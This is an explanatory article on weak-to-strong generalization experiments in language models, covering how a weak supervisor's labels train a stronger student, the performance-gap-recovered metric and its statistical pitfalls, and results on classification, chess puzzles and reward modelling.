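# How weak-to-strong gains vary with capability gap and task family in language models

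## How a weaker model is used to train a stronger one

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a language model learns a task from a weaker model's answers and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect and ran the first large set of experiments on it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The stronger model's gain varies greatly with the task and with the gap in capability between the two models.

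Developers build language models in stages. During pretraining, they adjust a model's internal connections until it predicts text well, using billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model has broad abilities but isn't specialized for any task. Finetuning then adapts it to one task through much shorter training on a narrow dataset, such as questions paired with answers.

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model teaches a stronger one. Usually the stronger model is the teacher, a practice called distillation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to pass abilities from a powerful model to another, but adds that it cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a powerful model to start from.

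### The three runs

The experiment needs a small and a large pretrained model, and a task with known correct answers. For example, a research group might have 20,000 yes/no questions, each with a short passage and a correct answer, and another 2,000 set aside as a test. It would split the 20,000 in half.

In the first run, the group finetunes the small model on the first half, using the correct answers. This model, called the supervisor, scores 70% on the test questions. It then answers the 10,000 questions in the second half, which it has never seen. The group stores these answers as the weak labels, and about 3,000 of them are wrong. A weak label can be hard, meaning a single answer, or soft, meaning a probability such as 0.8 for "yes".

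The weak supervisor labels the second half of the questions because it was not trained on them. Models tend to do better on examples from their own training, so labels for the first half would overstate the supervisor's ability and leak some of the correct answers to the stronger model. Burns and colleagues also kept related items, such as two built on the same question, in the same half.

In the second run, the group takes the large model straight from pretraining and finetunes it on the second half, using the weak labels instead of the correct answers and without marking which 3,000 are wrong. Finetuning with the ordinary training loss and no correction for label errors is called naive finetuning. The resulting model, the student, scores 78%.

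In the third run, the group finetunes a fresh copy of the large model on the correct answers, and it scores 90%. This score is the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues use as a proxy for everything the strong model knows about the task. The proxy is imperfect because a better training method might get more out of the same model.

The supervisor scored 70, the student scored 78, and the student's ceiling was 90. If the student had copied its supervisor perfectly, it would also have scored 70. Burns and colleagues combine these scores into one ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR).

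The researchers have the correct answers throughout. They use them to train the supervisor, find the ceiling and score the models at the end, and set them aside only during the second run. This creates some risk that a team will mislead itself, because it can keep adjusting its methods until the score against the correct answers looks good. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked against correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of the classification datasets.

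"Weak" and "strong" came down to pretraining compute in these experiments. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, and spanned seven orders of magnitude, so the largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. (The "GPT-2-level" supervisor that appears in many accounts of this work is a small member of that series, not GPT-2 itself.)

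### Why put a small model in charge of a large one

The experiment simulates training a model when correct answers are unavailable, which is the only case in which anyone would train a product this way.

Companies shape the behaviour of chatbots largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they liked more common. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues consider an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so the reviewer would be a weak supervisor whose feedback contains many mistakes.

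OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), explains why the experiments use a small model to supervise a large one. Researchers could not directly study people supervising models much smarter than themselves, because such models did not exist, so they used a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of the superhuman one. By April 2026 the problem looked less remote. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which uses the same substitution, points out that models already write vast amounts of code and help develop their successors. The technical account of that project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, keeps the design almost unchanged. Its supervisor has half a billion parameters and its student has four billion. Both come from Alibaba's open Qwen family, and each has separate training data.

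The design works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, and no human has to label anything between runs. Researchers can therefore repeat the experiment for dozens of pairs and plot how the student's score changes with the size of either model, which would be impractical with human supervisors.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analogy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so they may find it much easier to imitate their supervisors than today's students do. Many of the test tasks have also probably appeared in some form in pretraining data, with answers from competent people, so today's students' abilities may be easier to elicit than those of a model whose knowledge goes beyond anything people have written down. Both problems make the measured gains look better than they would in the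 real case.

### Why the student might do better than its supervisor, and why it might not

The optimistic argument is that the student may already have learned the relevant ability in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has presumably also learned much of what it takes to tell whether code follows the user's instructions. If so, Burns and colleagues argue, the supervisor only has to bring out that ability rather than teach the student something new.

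In the invented case, the large model can already read. The 10,000 labels, 30% of them wrong, would be a poor way to teach reading, but they only need to indicate which task to do with the passage, such as answering the question, judging the tone, guessing the author or continuing the text. Labels that are right 70% of the time fit answering the question far better than they fit the other tasks, and that may be enough. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) formalizes this intuition in a mathematical model, where the prerequisites for the effect include an informative supervisor, a detectable signal in the pretraining data, and enough alignment between what pretraining instilled and the task.

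The training method itself gives reason for pessimism, because finetuning pushes the student towards the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and a large model has ample capacity to reproduce a small one's errors. Suppose the supervisor tends to answer "yes" whenever the passage repeats words from the question. The student can easily learn this habit, and answering correctly except when the words match fits the weak labels better than always answering correctly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student should replicate its supervisor and gain nothing. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the effect counterintuitive because the student does not merely imitate its supervisor, even though the training objective rewards imitation.

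Neither argument is conclusive by itself. Real finetuning is short and uses limited data, so the student never copies the supervisor completely. The kind of errors the supervisor makes could affect how closely the student copies it, and the task could affect how much relevant ability the student already has.

Copying the labels faithfully is the right behavior for a model when the labels express what people want. The experiment concerns a narrower situation, in which people know what they want but cannot tell which output provides it, so their labels contain errors they would correct if they could see them.

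### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on language classification, chess puzzles and reward modelling.

The classification tasks come from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The team turned all of them into two-way decisions. For example, a multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer that is either right or wrong. One of the datasets, *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), already consisted of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. Each question is paired with a paragraph from Wikipedia. In one item, the question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. According to the paragraph, the team has reached the finals once and lost to Pittsburgh in 2016, so the reader has to infer that the answer is no.

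"Correct" here means whatever the dataset's annotators chose, and these labels, against which every model is scored, contain some noise. In the BoolQ paper, three authors rechecked 110 items and settled on an answer for each. The original annotations matched their answers 90% of the time. About half of the mismatches were debatable cases, and the rest were plain errors.

The chess puzzles come from lichess.org. The model reads the moves of a game so far, as text, and has to write the best next move. In one easy puzzle, White has just moved a rook to c1, facing Black's queen along an open file. The right answer is "Qxc1+", in which the queen takes the rook and gives check. The move lets a white bishop take the queen, but Black's rook then mates on e1. Some puzzles take several moves to solve, but only the first move counts.

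A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a single number instead of text. It reads a conversation and a possible reply, and the number should be higher the more people would like the reply. RLHF depends on a reward model because people can compare only so many replies by hand. The reward model learns from their comparisons and then scores the chatbot's replies during training.

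To predict which of two replies a person will prefer, the reward model scores both and compares. If the scores are s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the second reply is

σ(s₂ − s₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor is a small reward model, and these probabilities are its weak labels.

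In a typical item, a user might ask how to get red wine out of a white shirt. One reply lists the steps, the other recommends a dry cleaner, and the label records which one a human rater picked. OpenAI keeps the ChatGPT comparisons private, but public collections are similar. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes one called HH-RLHF, for which crowdworkers wrote the queries and chose between two model replies, often after several turns of conversation. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step and measured only how often a reward model picks the reply that people picked.

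These families differ in more than subject matter. The training recipes were not the same either:

| | Classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces | one of two answers | a move, written as text | a score for each reply |
| Weak labels | soft | hard | soft |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | low, with many legal moves | 50% |
| Passes over the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
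| Early stopping | yes, judged by the weak labels | no | no |

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a held-out set stops improving, can limit how much of the supervisor's error the student learns. A difference between chess and classification could therefore come from the hard labels, or from five passes over the data instead of two, rather than from chess itself.

Students beat their supervisors in all three task families, but by very different margins. They did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to the problem that prompted the research. Burns and colleagues did not explain why the same procedure worked well on classification but poorly on reward modelling. Another question is whether the gains shrink as the gap between supervisor and student widens, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems far more capable than they are.

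## Measuring the gap and the share of it that is recovered

Whether gains shrink as the gap widens depends on how researchers measure both. They use two different gaps and several measures of success, and the same results can show gains growing on one measure and shrinking on another.

### Compute gap and accuracy gap

The compute gap is the ratio of the student's pretraining compute to the supervisor's. The accuracy gap is the ceiling minus the supervisor's accuracy, in percentage points. In the hypothetical example with 20,000 questions, the supervisor scored 70% and the ceiling was 90%, so the accuracy gap is 20 points.

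A pair of models has one compute gap, but its accuracy gap varies by task. Suppose a student took a thousand times as much compute to pretrain as its supervisor. The supervisor might score 94% against a ceiling of 96% when judging whether film reviews are positive, but 60% against a ceiling of 90% on science questions. The accuracy gap would then be two points for the film reviews and thirty for the science questions.

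Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, to pick the preferred reply in six datasets of comparisons. The accuracy gap between the models was 3.5 percentage points on one dataset and 0.08 on another, where the models differed by one correct answer out of 1,222 test comparisons.

The accuracy gap also has a limit. Guessing gives 50% on a balanced yes/no task, so the gap can't exceed 50 points unless the supervisor does worse than chance. Errors in the answer key lower this limit further. Once larger students stop raising the ceiling, the compute gap can keep growing while the accuracy gap stays the same.

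Studies of open models often report only parameter counts, so readers have to estimate the compute. The research group EleutherAI used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, and assumed that training text grows in proportion to parameters. Under that assumption, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a 16-fold difference in size becomes a 256-fold difference in compute. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, the compute gap would be only 16-fold.

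### The performance gap recovered

PGR divides the gain by the accuracy gap. With w for the supervisor's accuracy, s for the student's and c for the ceiling,

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

In the invented case, the student scored 78%, so PGR is 8/20, or 40%. Rearranging the formula gives

gain = PGR × accuracy gap.

An 8-point gain gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 40% when the gap is 20 points and 80% when it is 10 points. PGR is negative when the student scores below its supervisor and exceeds 100% when the student scores above the ceiling.

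Theoretical papers often use error instead of accuracy. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes PGR in terms of excess risk, which is a model's error above the lowest achievable error. That lowest error cancels out of both subtractions, so if error means the share of wrong answers, PGR is the same as when it is calculated from accuracy. With another measure of error, such as the squared distance between prediction and truth, the same three models can have a different PGR.

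### A larger gain but a smaller share

A small image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how gain and PGR can move in opposite directions. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method for learning from unlabelled images. The team left both DINO models unchanged, trained a simple classifier on top of each using 40,000 photographs, and tested them on another 10,000.

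| | Smaller student (ResNet-50) | Larger student (ViT-B/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy gap | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| Gain | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The larger student gained nearly twice as much as the smaller one but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Its accuracy gap was 2.6 times as large and its PGR was 0.72 times as large, so its gain, the product of the two, was about 1.85 times as large. The larger student is the better choice for someone who wants the most accurate model, but weak supervision left more of its ability unused, with a shortfall from the ceiling of 10.7 points compared with 3.0 for the smaller student.

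### Three senses of shrinking and two ways to widen the gap

"Gains shrink" can mean that the student beats its supervisor by fewer points, recovers a smaller share of the accuracy gap, or performs worse after finetuning on weak labels than it did before. A researcher can widen the gap by using a larger student or a weaker supervisor. The invented figures below start from the familiar case and change one model at a time.

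| | Starting case | Larger student | Weaker supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Student before finetuning | 60% | 83% | 60% |
| Student after finetuning | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Ceiling | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Gain | 8 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| PGR | 40% | 42% | 50% |
| Effect of finetuning on the student | +18 points | −3 points | +15 points |

Gain and PGR rise in both new cases, but neither change is an obvious success. The larger student would have done better without the weak labels. Burns and colleagues found this in practice on chess puzzles, where some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without finetuning. In the last column, switching to a weaker supervisor raises both measures but lowers the student's accuracy from 78% to 75%.

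The conditions for a larger gain or a higher PGR also depend on how the gap is widened. With a fixed supervisor, the gain grows only if the student becomes more accurate. PGR grows only if the student's accuracy rises, for each point added to the ceiling, by more than the starting PGR. In the image experiment, the ceiling rose by 11.2 points and the student's accuracy by 3.5, or 0.31 points for each point of ceiling. This was below the starting PGR of 0.578, so PGR fell.

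If the student stays fixed and the supervisor gets weaker, the gain grows as long as the student loses less than one point for each point the supervisor loses. PGR grows if the student loses less than 1 − PGR points (0.6 in the starting case) for each point the supervisor loses. A student that relies partly on what it learned in pretraining can easily meet both conditions, so a larger gain under a weaker supervisor is poor evidence that weak supervision is working better.

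### When the accuracy gap is close to zero

Every measured accuracy contains some error, because test sets are finite and repeated training runs differ. If the errors in s, c and w are δs, δc and δw, the resulting error in PGR is approximately

(δs − PGR × δc − (1 − PGR) × δw) / (c − w).

The student's error counts in full, the other two count in part, and the accuracy gap divides the total. If the three errors are independent and each accuracy has the same standard error σ, the standard error of PGR is

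σ / (c − w) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²).

The square root lies between 1.22 and 1.41 for any PGR from 0 to 1. With a standard error of half a point in each accuracy, PGR is uncertain by about 3 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, and by at least 30 percentage points when the gap is 2 points. The approximation fails for gaps of half a point or less, because the measured gap could easily be zero or negative.

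In the image experiment, the rise in gain is better established than the fall in PGR. With 10,000 test photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, which gives PGR a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the smaller student and 3 for the larger. The 16-point fall in PGR is therefore about two standard errors, while the 3.5-point rise in gain is about five. Both calculations probably overstate the uncertainty, because all the models were tested on the same photographs and their errors partly cancel.

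*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports error margins for both accuracy and PGR. One student had an accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points and a PGR of 42.1% ± 4.2 points. These figures imply an accuracy gap of about 21 points, and 0.9 divided by 0.21 is about 4.2. The published PGR margin therefore reflects only the uncertainty in the student's accuracy and treats the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling as exact.

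Much smaller gaps produce absurd values. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied PGR to probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On its "authors" dataset, the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the PGRs of nine probing set-ups ranged from −2,380% to 538%. Le and colleagues, whose smallest gap was that single comparison, obtained PGRs above 1,000% and reported the gain in points alongside them.

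The gap can also be negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), Mistral-7B supervised Llama 3 8B. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%. A student that beat its supervisor would have had a negative PGR. The paper calls the measure invalid in such cases and leaves those table cells blank.

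Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) draws on an earlier impossibility theorem to explain that no method can guarantee an informative confidence interval from a finite sample without a known lower bound keeping the denominator away from zero. It is therefore sensible to check the denominator first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on a different subject, has a rule that would suit PGR. Under this rule, a researcher would draw many random resamples of the test items and compute the gain and the accuracy gap from each. If the middle 95% of the gaps included zero, the researcher would report no ratio. Otherwise, the researcher would report both the ratio and the accuracy gap used to compute it.

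### Counting from the untrained student

PGR takes no account of what the student could do before finetuning. Recovery over the untrained student does. With u for the student's accuracy before finetuning,

recovery = (s − u) / (c − u).

One measure of recovery is the share of the improvement from correct labels that weak labels also provide. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use this measure in *Trust Functions*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) had used a measure of the same form in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* to compare training on easy questions with training on hard ones. They measured improvement from the untrained strong model because it could greatly outperform a finetuned weak model in their experiments.

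In that situation a student can have a high PGR without learning anything. The larger student in the invented table scored 83% before finetuning, 13 points above its supervisor, so its PGR was already 54%. Finetuning lowered its PGR to 42%, which still looks like a success, but recovery measured from the student's score before finetuning is −27%.

The two measures share a numerator when written as shortfalls:

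1 − PGR = (c − s) / (c − w) and 1 − recovery = (c − s) / (c − u).

For any student below its ceiling, recovery is therefore lower than PGR if the untrained student beats the supervisor, and higher if it doesn't. For example, recovery was 12% for one OLMo2 student in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments, while PGR would have been about 83%.

Recovery becomes unstable when correct labels barely improve the student, for the same reason that PGR becomes unstable when the accuracy gap is small. It also depends on how researchers test the untrained model. Every untrained model scored 0% on chess in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' set-up, which reduces recovery to the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling. Burns and colleagues, whose models had seen chess games in pretraining, considered the untrained model a strong baseline. A reward model has no natural starting score, because the part that outputs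 the reward is new and would presumably do little better than chance before training.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a more practical comparison. A team with a limited set of correct labels could skip the supervisor and finetune the strong model on them directly. The paper's "outperforming ratio" is the excess risk of that model divided by the student's. A value below 1 means that direct finetuning was better, which can happen even when the student has a high PGR.

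### Averages and scoring rules

Most studies cover several datasets, and a few datasets with tiny gaps can dominate an average of PGRs. Burns and colleagues used the median across their classification tasks, which limits the influence of extreme values. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* averaged the underlying scores before computing a single ratio, which in effect weights each dataset by its gap. Its overall PGR was 56%. The median of its eleven per-dataset PGRs is 52%, but their unweighted mean is −70% because two datasets have nearly equal floors and ceilings.

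The median PGR can rise even when PGR falls on many individual datasets. Leaving out datasets with small gaps also distorts a trend if the omitted datasets change with model size, since the points on the curve then come from different tasks.

PGR also depends on the scoring rule. EleutherAI computed it from the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. On a yes/no task, AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a student might give every "yes" item a probability between 0.40 and 0.49 and every "no" item one below 0.30. Its AUC is 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it answers "no" every time and gets half of a balanced test wrong.

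AUC doesn't depend on where the cut-off is placed, so a student that only corrects its supervisor's badly placed cut-off can gain in accuracy without gaining in AUC. PGRs based on accuracy and on AUC therefore aren't interchangeable. AUC also doesn't apply to chess puzzles when the model just writes a move. AUC can also be near its maximum for every model. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999.

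### What a study needs to report

For readers to interpret a trend, a study needs to report:

- The supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy before and after finetuning, and the ceiling, for every pair of models and every dataset. Gain, PGR and recovery all follow from these four numbers, but a PGR alone reveals none of them.
- Which model changes along the trend. A full grid of supervisors and students is best, because when both grow together, the effect of a better supervisor can pass for an effect of the gap.
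- The number of test items and training runs, with a margin of error for the accuracy gap itself.
- The scoring rule, the method of averaging, and any datasets left out at some model sizes.
- The number of labels, the passes over the data and the stopping rule for each student and ceiling. Burns and colleagues gave the smaller image student 20 passes and the larger one 5, so model size wasn't the only difference between them.

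## What the first experiments found on classification, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues paired many supervisors with many students in each task family, so they could vary the size of one model while holding the other fixed. They measure model size as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The supervisors range from about a ten-millionth to a tenth of that compute, and the largest student is the GPT-4 base model. The results below come from naive finetuning unless otherwise noted.

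Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere on this grid. The share of the accuracy gap they recovered followed a different pattern in each family:

| | Classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual PGR | above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | from near zero to above 40% | roughly 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Larger student, same supervisor | PGR rises | PGR falls | PGR changes little |
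| Weaker supervisor, same student | PGR falls | PGR falls, eventually to near zero | PGR changes little |

In a side experiment on chess, the team listed the sizes of nine models from the family, and each took roughly 5 to 60 times as much compute as the next smaller one. If the main experiments used the same series, even the smallest gap between models was about a fivefold difference in compute.

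### Classification

The median PGR across the 22 classification datasets rose with both supervisor size and student size. It stayed above 20% even when a very weak supervisor taught a student with many orders of magnitude more compute.

A larger student usually had a higher gain and a higher PGR. Its ceiling was higher on most datasets, which widened the accuracy gap, and it recovered a larger share of that wider gap. A weaker supervisor lowered PGR. Burns and colleagues write that PGR on classification and reward modelling rose or stayed roughly constant as the gap between the models grew. For classification, this is true only when the gap grows because the student gets larger.

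The paper's two main figures for classification look contradictory. According to the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap under a "GPT-2-level" supervisor. A later section gives a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and an appendix gives an average of around 20% over a subset of the datasets for what seems to be the same pair.

The simplest explanation is that the GPT-2-level supervisor is larger than the smallest one. PGR rises with supervisor size, so the baseline figures of a half and a quarter could both be right. But the paper gives the same PGR, nearly 80%, for both descriptions of the pair after adding the confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident answers. The two descriptions could therefore refer to the same pair, in which case the baseline figures conflict.

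For the widest gap, 25% is the safer figure because the paper reports it specifically for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. If PGR rises with student size under every supervisor, then no smaller student recovered more than about 25% of the gap with the smallest supervisor, and the results above 50% must come from better supervisors.

Results vary widely around these medians. The paper also plots each dataset separately, with accuracy scales that run from 50% to 70% in one plot, 80% to 90% in another, 84% to 98% in a third, and across 40 points in several others. If a dataset's plot runs from 80% to 90%, the accuracy gap between any two models can't be much above 10 points. An error of half a point in each accuracy then produces an error of at least 6 percentage points in PGR, compared with less than 2 when the gap is 40 points.

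On some datasets, larger models finetuned on correct labels eventually did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The ceiling then falls as the student grows, so the accuracy gap narrows while the compute gap widens, and PGR can rise even if the student gets no better.

Readers can't tell which datasets these are because the team replaced their names in the plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. The published plots therefore don't show whether students recover less on the four ethics datasets than on the one about grammar. That would be very useful to know, and OpenAI must have the numbers. The paper does show eight datasets as a representative sample, but six of them are among the eight on which the team tuned its methods, so the sample is not an independent check.

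### Chess puzzles

On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and student accuracy stayed flat as student size increased. PGR rose substantially with better supervisors and could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. With a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, whereas on classification it rose.

This fall doesn't require larger students to play worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, and every student trained on its labels solves 40%. For a student with a ceiling of 55%, PGR is 10/25, or 40%. For a larger student with a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 10/50, or 20%. The gain is 10 points both times. (These figures are invented, but flat student curves under a rising ceiling are roughly what Burns and colleagues describe.)

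In 2023 Burns and colleagues also noted that the accuracy curves looked concave and might show inverse scaling, an actual decline in accuracy as the student gets larger. They left this remark out of the version they published at a machine-learning conference in 2024, so it is best treated as a tentative impression. The students mentioned earlier that scored below their own untrained level are firmer evidence of harm.

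Test-set noise is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The team tested on 5,000 puzzles, so each accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.7 points. When the accuracy gap is 20 points, this gives PGR a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, far less than the difference between 40% and zero.

When the capability gap was small, chess students recovered a share of the performance gap that would be respectable on classification. At wide gaps they recovered almost nothing, while the median classification dataset still shows a PGR of about 25%. Summaries of this work often present chess as a plain failure. BlueDot Impact's introductory article *What is weak to strong generalisation* uses chess as its worst case, where very weak supervisors led to almost no recovery. That is accurate for those supervisors, but a reader could easily conclude that the method doesn't work on chess.

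### Reward modelling

Reward models usually recovered about 10% of the accuracy gap. Even when the two models were fairly close in compute, PGR almost never exceeded 20%. (BlueDot Impact's article has "never", which is slightly too strong.)

In reward modelling, students don't do well even when the capability gap between them and their supervisors is small, so something other than the gap must be holding them back. If the gap were the main problem, closely matched pairs should do well, as they do on chess.

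The gains are tiny in percentage points. The plotted accuracies range from about 60% for the weakest supervisors to 72% for the highest ceilings, so the accuracy gap is at most about 12 points, and recovering a tenth of it adds little more than one point. A student with the same PGR would gain four points on a classification dataset with a 40-point gap.

One might blame the low PGR on the answer key. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so no model can match the raters' choices every time. But random errors in the test labels don't change PGR on average. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, then

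measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η) × true accuracy.

If a share η of the test labels is wrong at random, every difference between two accuracies shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2η. The factor cancels in PGR, which divides one such difference by another. If the true accuracy gap is 20 points, the student gains 2 of them, and 20% of the test labels are wrong, the measured gap is 12 points and the measured gain is 1.2, so PGR is 10% either way. Noisy test labels can therefore explain why the gains are so small in points, but not why students recover such a small share of the gap. Noise could still matter in training, where the supervisor and the ceiling model both learn from the raters' choices. The calculation also assumes random errors, and real disagreements between raters are unlikely to be random.

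The size of the test set is unknown, but the errors in the accuracies seem to be smaller than half a point. With half-point errors, pairs with very small accuracy gaps would often show PGRs above 20% by chance, and such values are rare.

The bar chart that opens the paper shows the three families side by side, but differences in setup make them harder to compare. The student is GPT-4 for classification and chess, but a smaller "3.5-level" model for reward modelling. The reward-modelling ceiling also includes an extra stage of training on the conversations.

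In the introduction to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the 2024 version. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because these experiments cover one private dataset and leave out the reinforcement learning step. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that the confidence loss, their best method for classification, doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data.

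### What else differed between the families

Besides the differences in labels and training recipe already described, the families differed in several other ways that could affect PGR. The full list is:

| | Classification | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | one of two classes | a move, written as text | a difference between two scores |
| Final layer before finetuning | new, copied from the weights for "0" and "1" | the pretrained layer | new, copied from the weights for an arbitrary token |
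| Weak labels | soft | hard | soft |
| Data for training the student | half of each dataset | 50,000 puzzles | half of a private collection |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Examples per update | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | yes, judged by the weak labels | none | none |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | low, with many legal moves | 50% |
| Accuracy scale of the plots | varies by dataset, with tops from 70% to 98% | 0% to 100% | 60% to 72% |
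| Known exposure in pretraining | probably similar questions for some tasks | games by players rated 1800 or higher | not described |

On classification, stopping training at the best possible moment, as judged by the correct answers, gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than early stopping based on weak labels. The weak-label rule therefore raised PGR by about 5 points. Reward models had no such rule, but adding 5 points to their PGR of 10% would still leave them well behind classification. Even stopping at the best possible moment raised their PGR by only about 5 points.

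Early stopping could matter more for chess. Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. In reward modelling, this decline began well before the end of one pass over the data. Chess students made five passes, a total of 250,000 training examples, without early stopping. Since the decline mainly affected wide gaps, long training could produce the pattern seen in chess, with good recovery at small gaps and poor recovery at wide ones. The paper reports early-stopping results for classification and reward modelling but not for chess, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

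A supervisor that does better than chance on a balanced two-way task gets more than half of its labels right, but a chess supervisor can do far better than chance and still be wrong on most puzzles. At the same compute gap, labels can therefore be mostly correct in one task family and mostly wrong in another. If nearly all of the smallest chess supervisors' moves are bad, that would explain why a student learns little from them.

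Hard labels make this worse because they leave out the supervisor's confidence. A soft label of 0.55 rightly gives the student much less information than one of 0.95. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning the supervisors' stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right. Classification students received these probabilities, but chess students received only the supervisor's top move, with no indication of whether it was a confident choice or nearly a toss-up.

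Differences in guessing rate cancel out of PGR if a model either knows an answer or guesses. Its accuracy is then g + (1 − g) × the share it knows, where g is the chance of guessing right. As with random errors in the key, the constant g drops out of every difference and the factor 1 − g cancels in the ratio. Gains in points do depend on the guessing rate, so they aren't comparable between chess and a two-way task.

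The final layer of a language model has a set of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model can write. For classification, the team replaced this layer with one that has two outputs, which started from the weights for "0" and "1", so the student could begin with some connection between its outputs and its existing knowledge of yes and no. A reward model's single output started from the weights of an arbitrary token, so its first scores had no particular meaning. Chess students kept the pretrained layer and wrote moves as they had before. Students in reward modelling therefore had to learn more from the weak labels, although these experiments don't show how much this hurt their performance.

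The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included many chess games, written as lists of moves. OpenAI included only games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. The student models had therefore seen a lot of competent play before they attempted the puzzles, which used the same notation. However, the games record the moves people played, while the puzzles ask for the best move.

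This makes the chess results harder to generalize to other models. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in positions similar to those they probably saw in training, but make many more illegal and poor moves when positions lack that familiar structure. A student that has seen fewer games, or sees the position in another format, might respond differently to weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues later changed the format, giving the model a list of pieces and their squares instead of the moves so far. They also tried several settings for generating the answer and kept each model's best score.

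### Which comparisons the design supports

The trends within each family are the most trustworthy results. Every chess student made five passes over 50,000 puzzles, so a change of recipe can't explain why PGR fell as students grew. A change of recipe can't explain the rise on classification either. But a fixed recipe may not suit every model size equally well, and the team tuned its classification settings only on smaller models.

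The opposite trends on classification and chess are therefore real, but the experiments can't separate the effects of chess itself, the training recipe and the supervisors' high error rate. A cleaner test would turn each puzzle into a yes/no question about one candidate move, as the team did with multiple-choice questions, and use the classification recipe. If PGR still fell as students got larger, the case that chess itself is responsible would be much stronger.

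Comparing all three families rules out some simple explanations. Neither hard labels nor too many passes over the data can be the general reason for poor recovery, because reward models had soft labels and made only one pass, yet did worst at small gaps. The lack of early stopping didn't prevent chess students from recovering more than 40% across small gaps. Explanations that combine several factors are still possible, such as long training that does harm only when the labels are mostly wrong.

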